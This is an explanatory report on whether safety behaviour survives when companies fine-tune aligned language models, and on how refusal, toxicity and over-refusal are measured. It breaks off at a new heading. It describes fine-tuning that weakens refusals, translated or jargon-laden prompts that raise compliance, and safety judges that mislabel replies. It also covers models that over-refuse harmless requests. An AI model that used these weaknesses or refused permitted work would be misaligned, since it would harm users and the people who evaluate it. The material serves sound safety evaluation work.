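# Toxic and harmful output in customised language models: how it is screened and reduced, and whether safety behaviour survives domain training

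## What companies change in a language model, and what safety behaviour they inherit

Rather than train a large language model from scratch, most companies start with an *aligned model*, one that its maker has trained to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. They adapt it to a narrower job, such as answering bank customers or explaining telecom standards, and the result is a *customised model*. Its developers usually want only better answers in their own field, but the adaptation may also change how the model responds to harmful requests. A company that tests only for accuracy will not notice this change.

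Fine-tuning a model that has already been fine-tuned is very common. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, and found large family trees in which fine-tuned models were fine-tuned again to make new ones. Model descriptions tend to get shorter from one generation to the next, so a company that picks a model several generations down may find little information about how earlier owners changed it.

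### A banking assistant, from maker to customer

*FinRAG-12B* (Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues, 2026) describes a banking assistant that the software vendor Kasisto built and that more than 40 financial institutions now use. Kasisto started with Google's Gemma 3 12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone may download. This version is instruction-tuned ("IT"), so it already follows instructions and refuses some requests.

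Google had trained the model on 12 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Kasisto trained it further on 143 million, about one for every 84,000 of Google's. Most of Kasisto's 98,648 training examples came from outside sources, including synthetic questions about company filings and passages from financial web pages. The other 17,795 came from real banking conversations. Training cost $1,800. The team then compressed the weights from 24 to 8.4 gigabytes so that the assistant could run on a single graphics card. When a customer types a question, a search system fetches passages from the bank's documents and adds them to the prompt, along with an instruction to answer only from those passages or reply "I don't know".

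The 17,795 banking examples train the model to say "I don't know". Each pairs a customer's question with passages that are on topic but lack the answer. Katerenchuk and colleagues call this "refusal calibration", though declining to answer for lack of evidence differs from refusing a harmful request. On 258 test questions, the finished assistant said "I don't know" 12.0% of the time, compared with 4.3% for the original Gemma.

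In a side experiment, a version trained only on the outside data gave that reply to one of 258 questions (0.4%), compared with eleven for Gemma. The numbers are small, but ordinary question-and-answer training seems to have nearly erased a cautious habit that nobody wanted to remove. A version trained on all the data mixed together declined 46.5% of the questions, and most of those refusals were wrong. Only training in two stages, with the outside data first, gave a usable balance. The paper reports no test with harmful prompts, so it is unknown whether Gemma's refusals of *harmful* requests went through similar swings.

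### How the maker instils refusals

A language model's first and longest training stage is *pre-training*, in which it learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably refuse harmful requests. In *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, Google DeepMind's Gemma Team (2025) describes filtering harmful material out of the pre-training text and then steering the model away from prohibited content in later stages.

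The first of those later stages is *supervised fine-tuning*. The maker collects prompts, pairs each with the answer it wants, and trains the model to reproduce those answers. For harmful prompts, that answer is a refusal. Next comes *preference training*, which uses two answers to each prompt, one marked as better. A popular version, direct preference optimization, trains on these pairs without first building a separate model to score answers, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains. For a harmful prompt, the better answer is a refusal and the worse one gives what was requested, so training favours the refusal over a specific bad alternative. Many makers add *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes answers and another model or a rule scores them.

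Safety examples are a small part of the training data for Olmo 3, a model with an openly published recipe. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists the data for the 7-billion-parameter "Think" version, which reasons at length before answering. Safety prompts were 89,642 of its 2,268,468 supervised examples (4%) and 11,881 of its 200,000 preference prompts (6%). The reinforcement learning stage covered mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat.

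Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested Olmo 3 after each training stage on SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests that a model should decline. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of them, though it did not necessarily refuse the rest, since a rambling continuation would also fail to help the user. In these tests, supervised fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the improvement, cutting the figure to 8.9% in the Think version and 3.0% in the plainer Instruct version. Preference training then raised both figures, which ended at 7.6% and 3.9% after reinforcement learning. Olmo's makers ran their own safety tests and found that the Think version's average score improved at every stage, so the two sets of results conflict on the effect of preference training.

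A newer recipe shows the individual steps. Reflection, the company behind the open-weight model Beam, sets them out in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026):

1. A model receives the written safety policy along with a request, and produces several candidate answers with their reasoning.
2. A judge model discards candidates that comply with a harmful request or refuse a harmless one.
3. A second model rewrites the surviving reasoning so that it no longer recites the policy.
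4. Training uses the request and the rewritten answer, with the policy itself removed.

These safety examples made up 1.6% of the supervised data for the "teacher" model that supplied Beam's safety behaviour. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the teacher for refusing or redirecting harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. This improved its handling of harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms but reduced its compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%. Reflection then trained the final model to imitate both this teacher and another specialised in capabilities, which reversed much of that shift. Refusals of harmful requests fell by 4.4%, and answers to harmless ones rose by 9.9%. Further training can therefore change a model's refusals even before its developer releases it.

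The safety behaviour a company inherits is therefore already incomplete. The released Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests in Reflection's own conversational test. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) found that Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct complied with none of 200 harmful requests in English, but with 13.7% on average when they translated the requests into dozens of other languages. A company whose customers write in one of those languages may start with weaker refusals than the English scores suggest.

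### Six ways to customise

Companies often combine several of these methods, as Kasisto did with instructions, documents and LoRA.

| Method | What the company supplies | Do the weights change? | Who controls the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System instructions | A standing text placed before each conversation | No | The company controls the text; whoever hosts the model controls the rest |
| Added documents | Files that a search system draws on for each question | No | The company controls the files; whoever hosts the model controls the rest |
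| Full fine-tuning | Example questions with answers | Yes, all of them | The company, if it holds the weights; otherwise the provider |
| LoRA (low-rank adaptation) | Example questions with answers | The originals stay fixed; small added matrices change | As for full fine-tuning; the holder can also detach the added part |
| Continued pre-training | A large body of raw domain text | Yes, usually all of them | The company, which normally needs its own copy |
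| Merging | Two or more finished models | Yes, by arithmetic | Whoever merges, though others may have trained the ingredients |

System instructions are the cheapest option but are too weak for some purposes. *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice* (2025), a study by Restack, which sells tools for deploying language models, found that fine-tuning on 100 examples gave a more conversational tone than instructions did. Giving the model documents to consult suits organisations whose facts change often or whose records must stay on site. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an open-weight model at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan that reads the hospital's documents inside a closed network.

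Control depends largely on who holds the weights. A hospital that runs its own fine-tuned copy has a frozen, version-controlled model that a vendor cannot silently change, as *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026) points out for software that reads radiology reports. Customers can instead send training examples to a provider through a programming interface. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes this arrangement, which lets customers change the model's behaviour without direct access to the weights. OpenAI is now closing this route, and gave notice in May 2026 that customers can create new fine-tuning jobs only until January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires their base model, according to a post on its user forum, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*.

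Ryt Bank went furthest towards full control by using a model developed in-house. *Banking Done Right* (2025), which describes the bank's assistant, presents this as a regulatory requirement, since a bank must be able to verify the model's training data and when it is updated. That requirement cannot apply to every bank, because many institutions use Kasisto's version of Gemma.

Unlike the other methods, continued pre-training often starts from the base model, before the maker has taught it any refusals. The company then has to do the instruction training itself, and if its examples contain no refusals, the finished model may never have been trained on one. Merging uses no training data. Its simplest form takes a weighted average of the corresponding weights in several models, which must all be fine-tuned versions of the same base model, according to *Model Merging* (2026).

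### What fine-tuning optimises

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeCOMM*, a study of telecom models, write the fine-tuning objective in one line:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[-\log P_{\theta}(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here $D$ is the company's set of examples, $x$ a question, $y$ the answer the company wants, and $\theta$ the weights being trained. $P_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model assigns to that answer. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make these answers as probable as possible.

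No term in this expression rewards or penalises refusing a harmful request. Refusals count only if $D$ contains some, and telecom datasets generally do not, according to Djuhera and colleagues. If refusals weaken, it is a side effect of the weights that produce them shifting to fit something else. The company's training curve would look normal throughout. Continued pre-training has the same gap, because its objective is the probability of each next word in the domain text.

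LoRA keeps the objective and restricts what can change. Take one weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. LoRA freezes it and trains two thin matrices, $B$ ($d$ by $r$) and $A$ ($r$ by $k$), so that the model computes with

$$W' = W + BA$$

In practice, $BA$ is also multiplied by a scaling factor. The number $r$ is the *rank*. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 64, $B$ and $A$ together have 64 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 524,288 trainable numbers, about 3% as many. Kasisto used rank 64, which is also the median among public adapters (sets of trained LoRA matrices) for the 32-billion-parameter model in a November 2026 census reported in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (2026).

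The product $BA$ is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix that can alter every entry of $W$, so training only 3% as many parameters does not in itself limit how much the model's behaviour can change. The rank limits the variety of the change, since all 4,096 columns of $BA$ are combinations of the same 64 columns of $B$. A small rank saves memory but does not guarantee that the model will keep refusing harmful requests.

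### Toxicity, harmful compliance and domain-specific harm

"Harmful output" covers several failures that need different tests.

Text is *toxic* if its wording is rude, hateful, threatening or sexually abusive. A support assistant that calls a customer an idiot for missing a payment produces toxic text, even though it has not helped anyone do anything dangerous.

*Harmful compliance* means answering a request that the model should have refused or redirected, however polite the answer is. Djuhera and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Tele-it, a publicly available telecom model, how to destroy a public base station. It replied with a calmly worded numbered list. A classifier that looks for abusive language would have little to flag in that reply.

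*Domain-specific harm* is output that is harmful by the standards of a profession. Katerenchuk and colleagues give the example of a bank customer who asks about the penalty for paying off a mortgage early. If the assistant invents a figure, the customer may rely on it and make an expensive decision. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not prevent this, because the question is legitimate and the tone courteous.

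A response can pass one safety measure and fail another, in almost any combination. A model might use a slur while refusing a request for malware, which makes the response toxic but not compliant. A medical assistant might refuse every prompt in a standard harmful-request test, then recommend an adult dose for a small child when a parent asks an innocent question.

The policy list in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* includes hate speech and harassment, instructions for harmful activities, and medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus. It has no entry for lending or legal advice, so a bank that builds on Gemma inherits no stated rule against, for example, giving a discriminatory reason for turning down a loan.

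### Where a company can act

A company can change the training data, for instance by adding harmful prompts paired with refusals, much as Kasisto added its "I don't know" examples. It can also change the weights, by correcting the LoRA update after training or by merging in a model that refuses more reliably. Or it can leave the model unchanged and add filters around it, such as a guard model, a separate classifier that screens prompts or responses while the system is in use. Ryt Bank's modular design likewise enforces safety without retraining the whole model.

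The maker's published scores usually cover only part of such a system. Google ran all its safety tests on Gemma 4, the successor to the model Kasisto started from, with filters switched off, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). Those results describe the model before any customer had trained it further or built a system around it.

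## How toxicity and harmfulness are measured, and how the measurements fail

A company that wants to know how its customised model responds to harmful requests has to run a test itself. Most such tests follow the same steps:

1. The team picks a set of prompts that a safe model should decline, usually a few hundred from a public benchmark.
2. It sends each prompt to the customised model and saves the reply.
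3. A *safety judge*, which is another model or a simple rule, labels each reply as safe or unsafe.
4. The team calculates the share of unsafe replies.
5. It puts the original model through the same steps and compares the results.

The share in step 4 usually goes by the name *attack success rate*, even when the "attack" is a plain request. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, give a definition that, with one reply per prompt, comes to

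$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\,x_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a prompt, $f(x_i)$ is the model's reply and $N$ is the number of prompts. The judge $c$ returns 1 if the reply does what the prompt asks and 0 if it does not, so any error in the judge directly affects the score.

The settings in step 2 also affect the results. Chat models normally receive the user's words between special markers, and Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) found in *SORRY-Bench* that leaving these out raised the compliance rates of Llama 2 and Gemma by 7 to 30 percentage points. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing only the limit on reply length could shift the attack success rate by up to 30% when the judge was a list of keywords.

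### What the prompt sets contain

HarmBench has 510 harmful requests: 200 plain ones, 100 for copyrighted text, 100 with background material and 110 with an image. To separate a model's willingness from its skill, HarmBench counts a reply outside the copyright set as a success if the model clearly tried to comply, even if the code it wrote would not run.

SORRY-Bench has 440 requests, ten for each of 44 topics. It also includes 20 rewritten versions of each request, which use slang, misspellings, other languages and similar changes. Adding technical terms raised compliance by 8 to 19 points in all eight models that Xie and colleagues tested, which is relevant to companies whose users write in jargon. Five of the topics cover unqualified advice, including legal advice, which most models give freely. A model built to give legal advice would therefore lose marks for doing so, and Xie and colleagues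 suggest that testers leave out topics they consider acceptable.

OR-Bench measures *over-refusal*, the habit of declining harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, give the example of a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. They had one language model write harmful prompts and turn each into harmless look-alikes, then kept those that a panel of three other models voted safe. The benchmark contains 80,000 harmless prompts, including a harder subset of about 1,000, and 600 toxic prompts for comparison. Across 32 models, the rank correlation between declining toxic prompts and declining harmless ones was 0.89, so most models that looked safer because they declined more toxic prompts also declined more harmless ones.

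Some test sets cover particular professions. MedSafetyBench consists of harmful medical requests, CARES also covers medicine, and TRIDENT covers finance, medicine and law. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) classes MedSafetyBench as a refusal benchmark, meaning that the only safe reply to its prompts is to decline.

### Toxicity classifiers

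Toxicity tests usually have a model complete text. In the procedure the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes, the model writes 25 continuations for each of the 100,000 English text openings in RealToxicityPrompts, and a classifier scores every continuation.

For most of the past decade that classifier was Perspective API, a free online service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. It returns a score between 0 and 1 for how "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" a text is. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service and list several weaknesses:

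- A score of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of readers would object. Jigsaw scaled the scores against a collection that was half toxic and half not, which resembles no real traffic. Researchers then chose their own cut-offs, often without reporting them.
- The service scores only the first 501 characters, roughly the opening 80 words of a chatbot's answer.
- It reacts to surface wording. In Jigsaw's own early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. An abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.
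- Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts in 2023, the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%, and a public ranking of 37 language models came out in a different order.

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will stay active only until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to another tool. After that, a company that scored its model with Perspective will be unable to score later versions the same way. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million existing texts, but companies cannot use these to score a new model's replies.

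The most widely used open alternative to Perspective is Detoxify, which a company can run on its own computers and keep at a fixed version. Its developers trained it on data from three public competitions run by Jigsaw, so it reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen, and according to its documentation it scores swearing as toxic whatever the author's intent. OpenAI's free moderation service has a fixed list of thirteen categories, but OpenAI can change the model behind it, much as Jigsaw did with Perspective.

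Even a perfect toxicity classifier would miss most of what can go wrong in a profession. In an early test of this, *Walking a Tightrope* (Hung, Ben Rim and colleagues, 2023) used Detoxify and SafetyKit to score answers from GPT-3.5 and several smaller models, some of them fine-tuned on legal or medical data. Every model scored above 0.94 out of 1 on every legal and medical dataset.

The team then read ten medical and ten legal answers and found problems in eight of the medical ones and three of the legal ones. One answer referred to pictures that the patient had supposedly sent, though the model could not process images. Another advised cleaning a dog bite when the reference answer called for an injection. Twenty answers are far too few to estimate an error rate, and the models are long obsolete. The dog-bite advice still shows the mismatch, because it contains nothing that a classifier for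 abusive language could detect.

### Safety judges and how often they agree with people

A judge of harmful compliance has to assess the request and the reply together. Some judges began as guard models. Meta's Llama Guard labels a conversation as safe or unsafe and names the type of hazard. WildGuard detects harmful prompts, harmful replies and refusals. For HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Llama 2 to recognise when a harmful request has succeeded. *Keyword matching* takes the least compute. It counts a reply as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I cannot" and counts any other reply as a success.

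Xie and colleagues compared these judges with human labels on thousands of replies to SORRY-Bench prompts. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of replies on which judge and human agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Correcting for chance matters because people labelled about 70% of the replies as refusals, so a judge that labelled every reply a refusal would agree with them about 70% of the time but have a kappa of zero.

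| Judge | What it is | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench's own judge | Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on 2,640 labelled replies | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o | General-purpose model with written instructions | 0.79 |
| WildGuard | Guard model that also detects refusals | 0.61 |
| HarmBench classifier | Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned on HarmBench's criteria | 0.53 |
| Llama Guard 2 | Guard model from Meta | 0.39 |
| Keyword matching | List of refusal phrases | 0.37 |
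| Perspective API | Toxicity classifier | 0.01 |

The comparison favours the top-scoring judge, which was trained on replies to the same 440 requests used in the test. The other tools had not seen those requests before. Llama Guard was also at a disadvantage because it looks for harmful content, and a reply can engage with a bad request without containing any. Perspective's poor result is harder to explain this way. Its agreement with people was barely above chance, so a toxicity score cannot substitute for a measure of harmful compliance.

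Fraser and colleagues illustrate how these measurements fail with replies from two small models that they had fine-tuned. When asked for insults to use at a family dinner, one model gave a mild remark about the economy and the other a string of abuse. SORRY-Bench's judge marked both replies as compliant, while Perspective scored them 0.040 and 0.899 respectively. When asked to write something cruel about Asian students, one of the models produced a reply scolding the user in one run and a xenophobic rant in another. Perspective scored the scolding 0.548 and the rant 0.654, so both would pass as non-toxic at the common cut-off of 0.7.

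### The apostrophe error

Keyword matching can work well on models that refuse in stock phrases. Cui and colleagues checked it against GPT-4's verdicts on samples from two unmodified models and found discrepancies of 1.2% and 2.4%. Customisation can change how a model phrases or even punctuates a refusal, so a keyword list that worked before may miss it.

In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) tested small models adapted to healthcare, law and finance. Each model received the 200 plain HarmBench requests, and a script searched the first 600 characters of every reply for 24 refusal phrases. The first version of the paper reported that Llama 3.2 1B had lost most of its refusals after training on legal text, with an attack success rate of 0.702. But the model had often written "can't" with a curly apostrophe, and the phrase list used straight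 ones, so the script counted those refusals as successful attacks. When Paramkusham converted the apostrophes and rescored the saved replies, the rate fell to 0.102. The original model's rate also fell, from 0.130 to 0.085, so the apparent increase after legal training shrank from 57 percentage points to less than two.

The usual safeguards, repeating the training and comparing with the original model, would not have caught this error. Paramkusham had trained the legal model three times with different random seeds, and all three versions looked far worse than the original, at 0.840, 0.490 and 0.775. The judge made the same mistake each time, so repetition could not correct it. Comparing with the original model did not cancel the error either, because the original used far fewer curly apostrophes in its refusals. The error was even larger when Llama 3.2 1B was given an extra set of weights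 that Paramkusham had trained on safety data. The model then seemed to answer 98.5% of harmful requests, but the corrected figure was 10.5%.

### The same test, run twice

Chance also affects the scores. Language models normally pick each word with some randomness, which a setting called *temperature* controls. At zero the model always picks the most likely word, and at higher values its choices vary more. A starting number called the random seed determines the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples.

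Fraser and colleagues measured how much safety scores vary when models are fine-tuned with different random seeds. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on two general question-and-answer datasets of identical size, five times each with different seeds. They saved a copy after every pass through the data and tested the copies on SORRY-Bench. In the most extreme case, a Llama model after four passes complied with either 73% or 82% of the harmful requests, depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 requests out of 440 between models that a developer would regard as identical. Repeated tests of a single model also gave different scores, and the fine-tuned models generally varied more than the originals.

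Compliance rose well above the original model's level in all four combinations of model and dataset, so a single run would have been enough to show the increase, but not to show whether one remedy beats another by five points. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the Llama models' average harmfulness but made no clear difference to Mistral's, so testing at 0 may understate how harmful the output will be at the product's normal temperature.

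Providers can also restrict testing of their models. While Fraser and colleagues were running the benchmark on GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because ten of the test prompts are requests for political persuasion. They had to finish the test with 430 prompts.

### When a broken model looks dangerous, or safe

Much of the same team then examined what happens when fine-tuning damages a model's ability to hold a conversation, in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models on five harmless datasets. Two of these, ARC (multiple-choice science questions) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), called for very short answers. The team then sent each model 1,840 harmful prompts from four sources and used Llama Guard 3 to label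 the replies.

After training on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters often answered harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard labelled many of these replies unsafe, although a letter such as "B" contains no harmful information. The model's harmfulness score rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. The same model trained on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, scored 5.2%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues read the replies and found incoherent text and unreliable labels, so these scores do not reliably show whether training made the model more or less harmful.

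A judge that checks for refusals would make the opposite error. SORRY-Bench's rules count any reply without useful content as a refusal, so a model that answered "B" to every prompt would get a perfect safety score.

One way to detect the problem is to measure *perplexity*, which shows how improbable a text looks to a separate language model:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t \mid w_{<t})\right)$$

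Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the reply and $p(w_t \mid w_{<t})$ is the probability of each token given the ones before it. Incoherent replies tend to have high perplexity. Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured perplexity with GPT-2, an old model, and found that Llama Guard's harmfulness scores rose as perplexity rose. They recommend reporting perplexity next to every safety score.

Coherent models produced conflicting results too. After training on school mathematics, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored well below its original harmfulness level on SORRY-Bench prompts but above it on BeaverTails-Intent prompts. Results also conflicted between judges. As a 1-billion-parameter Llama model was trained further on general instructions, its harmfulness score from Llama Guard fell while SORRY-Bench's judge recorded more compliance. Both trends may be real, since a model can refuse less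 often and still give safe answers.

### No failures in 200 prompts

Suppose a bank's assistant declines all 200 prompts in a test, and the judge makes no mistakes. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^{200}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^{200} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.015$$

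The assistant might still comply with up to 1.5% of such requests. When no prompt produces a failure, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of prompts. The limit is much higher for individual topics. If the assistant has no failures on SORRY-Bench's ten prompts about a single topic, its failure rate on that topic could still be as high as 26%. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the bank would need about 30,000 different prompts without a failure.

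A rate of 1.5% would mean 15,000 harmful answers if the service handled a million conversations and every one contained a request like those in the test. Most bank customers make no such request. If one conversation in a thousand contained one, the same rate would mean about 15 harmful answers.

Neither number is a forecast, because the calculation treats the test prompts as a random sample of harmful requests, and they are far from random. Mazeika and colleagues deliberately removed requests that many people might make for innocent reasons, but customers often ask ambiguous questions. The basic SORRY-Bench prompts are all single commands in English, whereas customers ask questions, switch languages and return to a subject after several turns. The true rate could be higher or lower than the test suggests. To estimate it, the bank would need people to label a random sample of its own conversations.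 That sample would also include harmless questions with harmful answers, which refusal benchmarks leave out.

### What a sound before-and-after test requires

Both models need the same prompts, settings and judge, so that customisation is the only difference between them. The prompts should come from at least two general benchmarks and one for the profession. Each benchmark should have its own score, because an average would hide conflicting results like those from SORRY-Bench and BeaverTails-Intent.

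Repeated runs show how much of a difference in results could be due to chance. Fraser and colleagues argue that five runs of one model can be more useful than single runs of five models. Labelling takes little computing time, as SORRY-Bench's judge can label all 440 replies in about ten seconds on one graphics card. Retraining with several seeds takes more, but a company that plans to release one particular model can concentrate on testing that model repeatedly.

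The comparison should also be prompt by prompt. For example, a model might answer 5 of 200 harmful prompts before fine-tuning and 11 afterwards, because eight refusals became answers and two answers became refusals. Although the rate more than doubled, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time if changes in either direction were equally likely. The result is therefore a reason to test more prompts, but it does not prove that fine-tuning caused harm.

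The team should check the judge on the customised model's replies, where it is likely to make new errors. People should label a random sample of these replies, including some that the judge passed as safe, and measure their agreement with the judge. Mazeika and colleagues also suggest testing the judge on three difficult kinds of reply: a refusal that goes on to comply, a random harmless paragraph, and harmful text unrelated to the request. Keyword matching inherently misclassifies the first two. The team should keep every reply, as Paramkusham did, so that it can rescore them if the judge proves faulty.

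Finally, the test has to check that the model still works, by measuring its accuracy on the company's own task and the perplexity of its replies to harmful prompts. For a model that gives only short answers, Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest rewriting the harmful prompts in the format the model will be used with, such as multiple choice. Running OR-Bench's harmless prompts before and after customisation shows whether any drop in harmful answers came from the model refusing more requests of every kind.

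## Experiments with harmless general data and with added documents

The most direct way to find out whether customisation weakens refusals is to run the same safety test on an aligned model before and after fine-tuning it on harmless data, keeping everything else fixed.

Most of these experiments use two public collections of general instructions with answers, Alpaca from Stanford University and Dolly from the software company Databricks. Dolly has about 15,000 examples of tasks such as answering questions and summarising text.

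### The 2023 result and later attempts to repeat it

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) first drew wide attention to the problem in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's interface and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat on their own machines, for one *epoch* (one pass through the data). They tested the models with 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that the two companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every reply from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of replies that scored 5.

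| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

For Llama 2 and Alpaca, the number of harmful replies rose from 1 to 53 out of 330. Each model has two starting rates because each data set came with its own system prompt, which Qi and colleagues used both before and after training. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the most affected. Deliberately training on a few harmful examples did much more damage than training on either harmless data set.

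Later experiments confirm that harmless data can weaken refusals, but not that it always does. Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned small Llama and Mistral models on Alpaca and Dolly, and saw compliance with harmful requests rise. To test whether fine-tuning itself was the cause, they kept the questions, replaced the human-written answers with ones the Llama model had generated, and trained it on those. Compliance ended only slightly above the original level, so most of the earlier rise came from the new content or format of the human-written answers.

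By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini complied with fewer harmful requests on average after fine-tuning. OpenAI's training log showed a check against its usage policies before the model became available, and Fraser and colleagues suspect that the company had added its own safeguards. Stanford HAI had warned in 2024 that fine-tuning through an interface makes closed models nearly as risky as open ones. The GPT-4o-mini result suggests that a provider can reduce that risk, although the fine-tuned model still produced threats and sexual insults that the original had not.

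Training on school mathematics also had mixed effects when Vishnubhotla and colleagues chose the most accurate version of each model, as a developer would. The share of replies that Llama Guard labelled harmful rose from 9.4% to 11.2% in Llama with 1 billion parameters and from 5.1% to 6.9% in Llama with 8 billion. It barely changed in Qwen with 8 billion parameters (6.8% to 7.0%) and fell from 27.0% to 8.5% in Qwen with 4 billion. The judge and prompts differ from those used in 2023, so the sizes of the changes are not comparable, but the fall in the smaller Qwen shows that a model with weak refusals can improve.

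### Toxicity before and after light fine-tuning

Harmful compliance and toxicity can change separately, so toxicity needs to be tested on its own. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, ran three comparisons on small models from Google, Meta and Microsoft. Each model responded to 2,400 prompts: 1,000 sampled at random from RealToxicityPrompts, 1,000 from that dataset's most toxic entries, and 400 about race, gender, age or religion. A classifier scored up to 50 tokens of each response from 0 to 1, and responses scoring above 0.5 counted as toxic. The classifier detects abuse aimed at groups, so it may miss a personal insult or a threat.

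The researchers first compared base models with the versions their developers had trained to follow instructions, though Microsoft had not released base versions of its Phi models. They then fine-tuned the instruction-trained versions on Dolly for one epoch with LoRA.

| Model | Base model | Maker's tuned version | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
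| Gemma 2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3 mini | not released | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | not released | 3.9% | 6.4% |

The makers' training reduced toxicity in all four models with a base version, and training on Dolly reversed most or all of that reduction in three of them. Gemma 2B ended up more toxic than its base model, so losing the effect of its maker's training cannot fully explain the result. After training on Dolly, all six models had toxicity rates between 5.8% and 8.8%, although they had started much further apart. This might mean that Dolly training moves models towards a common rate, but the base models' rates fall in a similar range.

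To decide which differences were real, Hawkins and colleagues used a Bayesian comparison of the raw scores:

$$y_{ij} \sim t(\nu, \mu_j, \sigma_j)$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the toxicity score of response $i$ from model $j$, $\mu_j$ is the model's typical score and $\sigma_j$ is the spread. The $t$-distribution resembles a bell curve but allows more extreme values, and $\nu$ controls how many. The method starts with loose assumptions about $\mu$ and $\sigma$, then uses the scores to calculate a range of plausible values for $\mu_1-\mu_2$. If that range excludes zero, the difference is called "credible". Hawkins and colleagues preferred this to an ordinary significance test, which can flag trivial differences when there are thousands of responses.

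By this standard, the makers' training credibly lowered toxicity in all four models, and tuning on Dolly credibly raised it in every model except Llama 2. One weakness of the method is that a $t$-distribution gives little influence to extreme scores, which are the scores toxic responses receive. The percentages count those responses directly, so it is reassuring that the two measures agree. Compression may explain part of the increase after tuning on Dolly, because the names of the Dolly-tuned models indicate that training started from compressed 4-bit copies.

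The third comparison covered twelve versions that other developers had published on Hugging Face, two for each of the six models. Eight were more toxic than the maker's version and four were less toxic. None of the four fell by more than 0.3 percentage points, while the largest rise was in a version of Phi-3, from 3.5% to 10.0%. A customer-support version of Gemma 2B rose from 1.1% to 2.4%. On the most toxic prompts alone, a German version of Llama 3.1 was credibly less toxic than the original (5.7% against 7.2%) and a Chinese version was credibly more toxic (10.2%). Hawkins and colleagues did not know exactly how the developers had trained these models, so the comparison shows how much toxicity varies in practice but not why. None of the twelve came with published safety results.

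### The same data in nine languages

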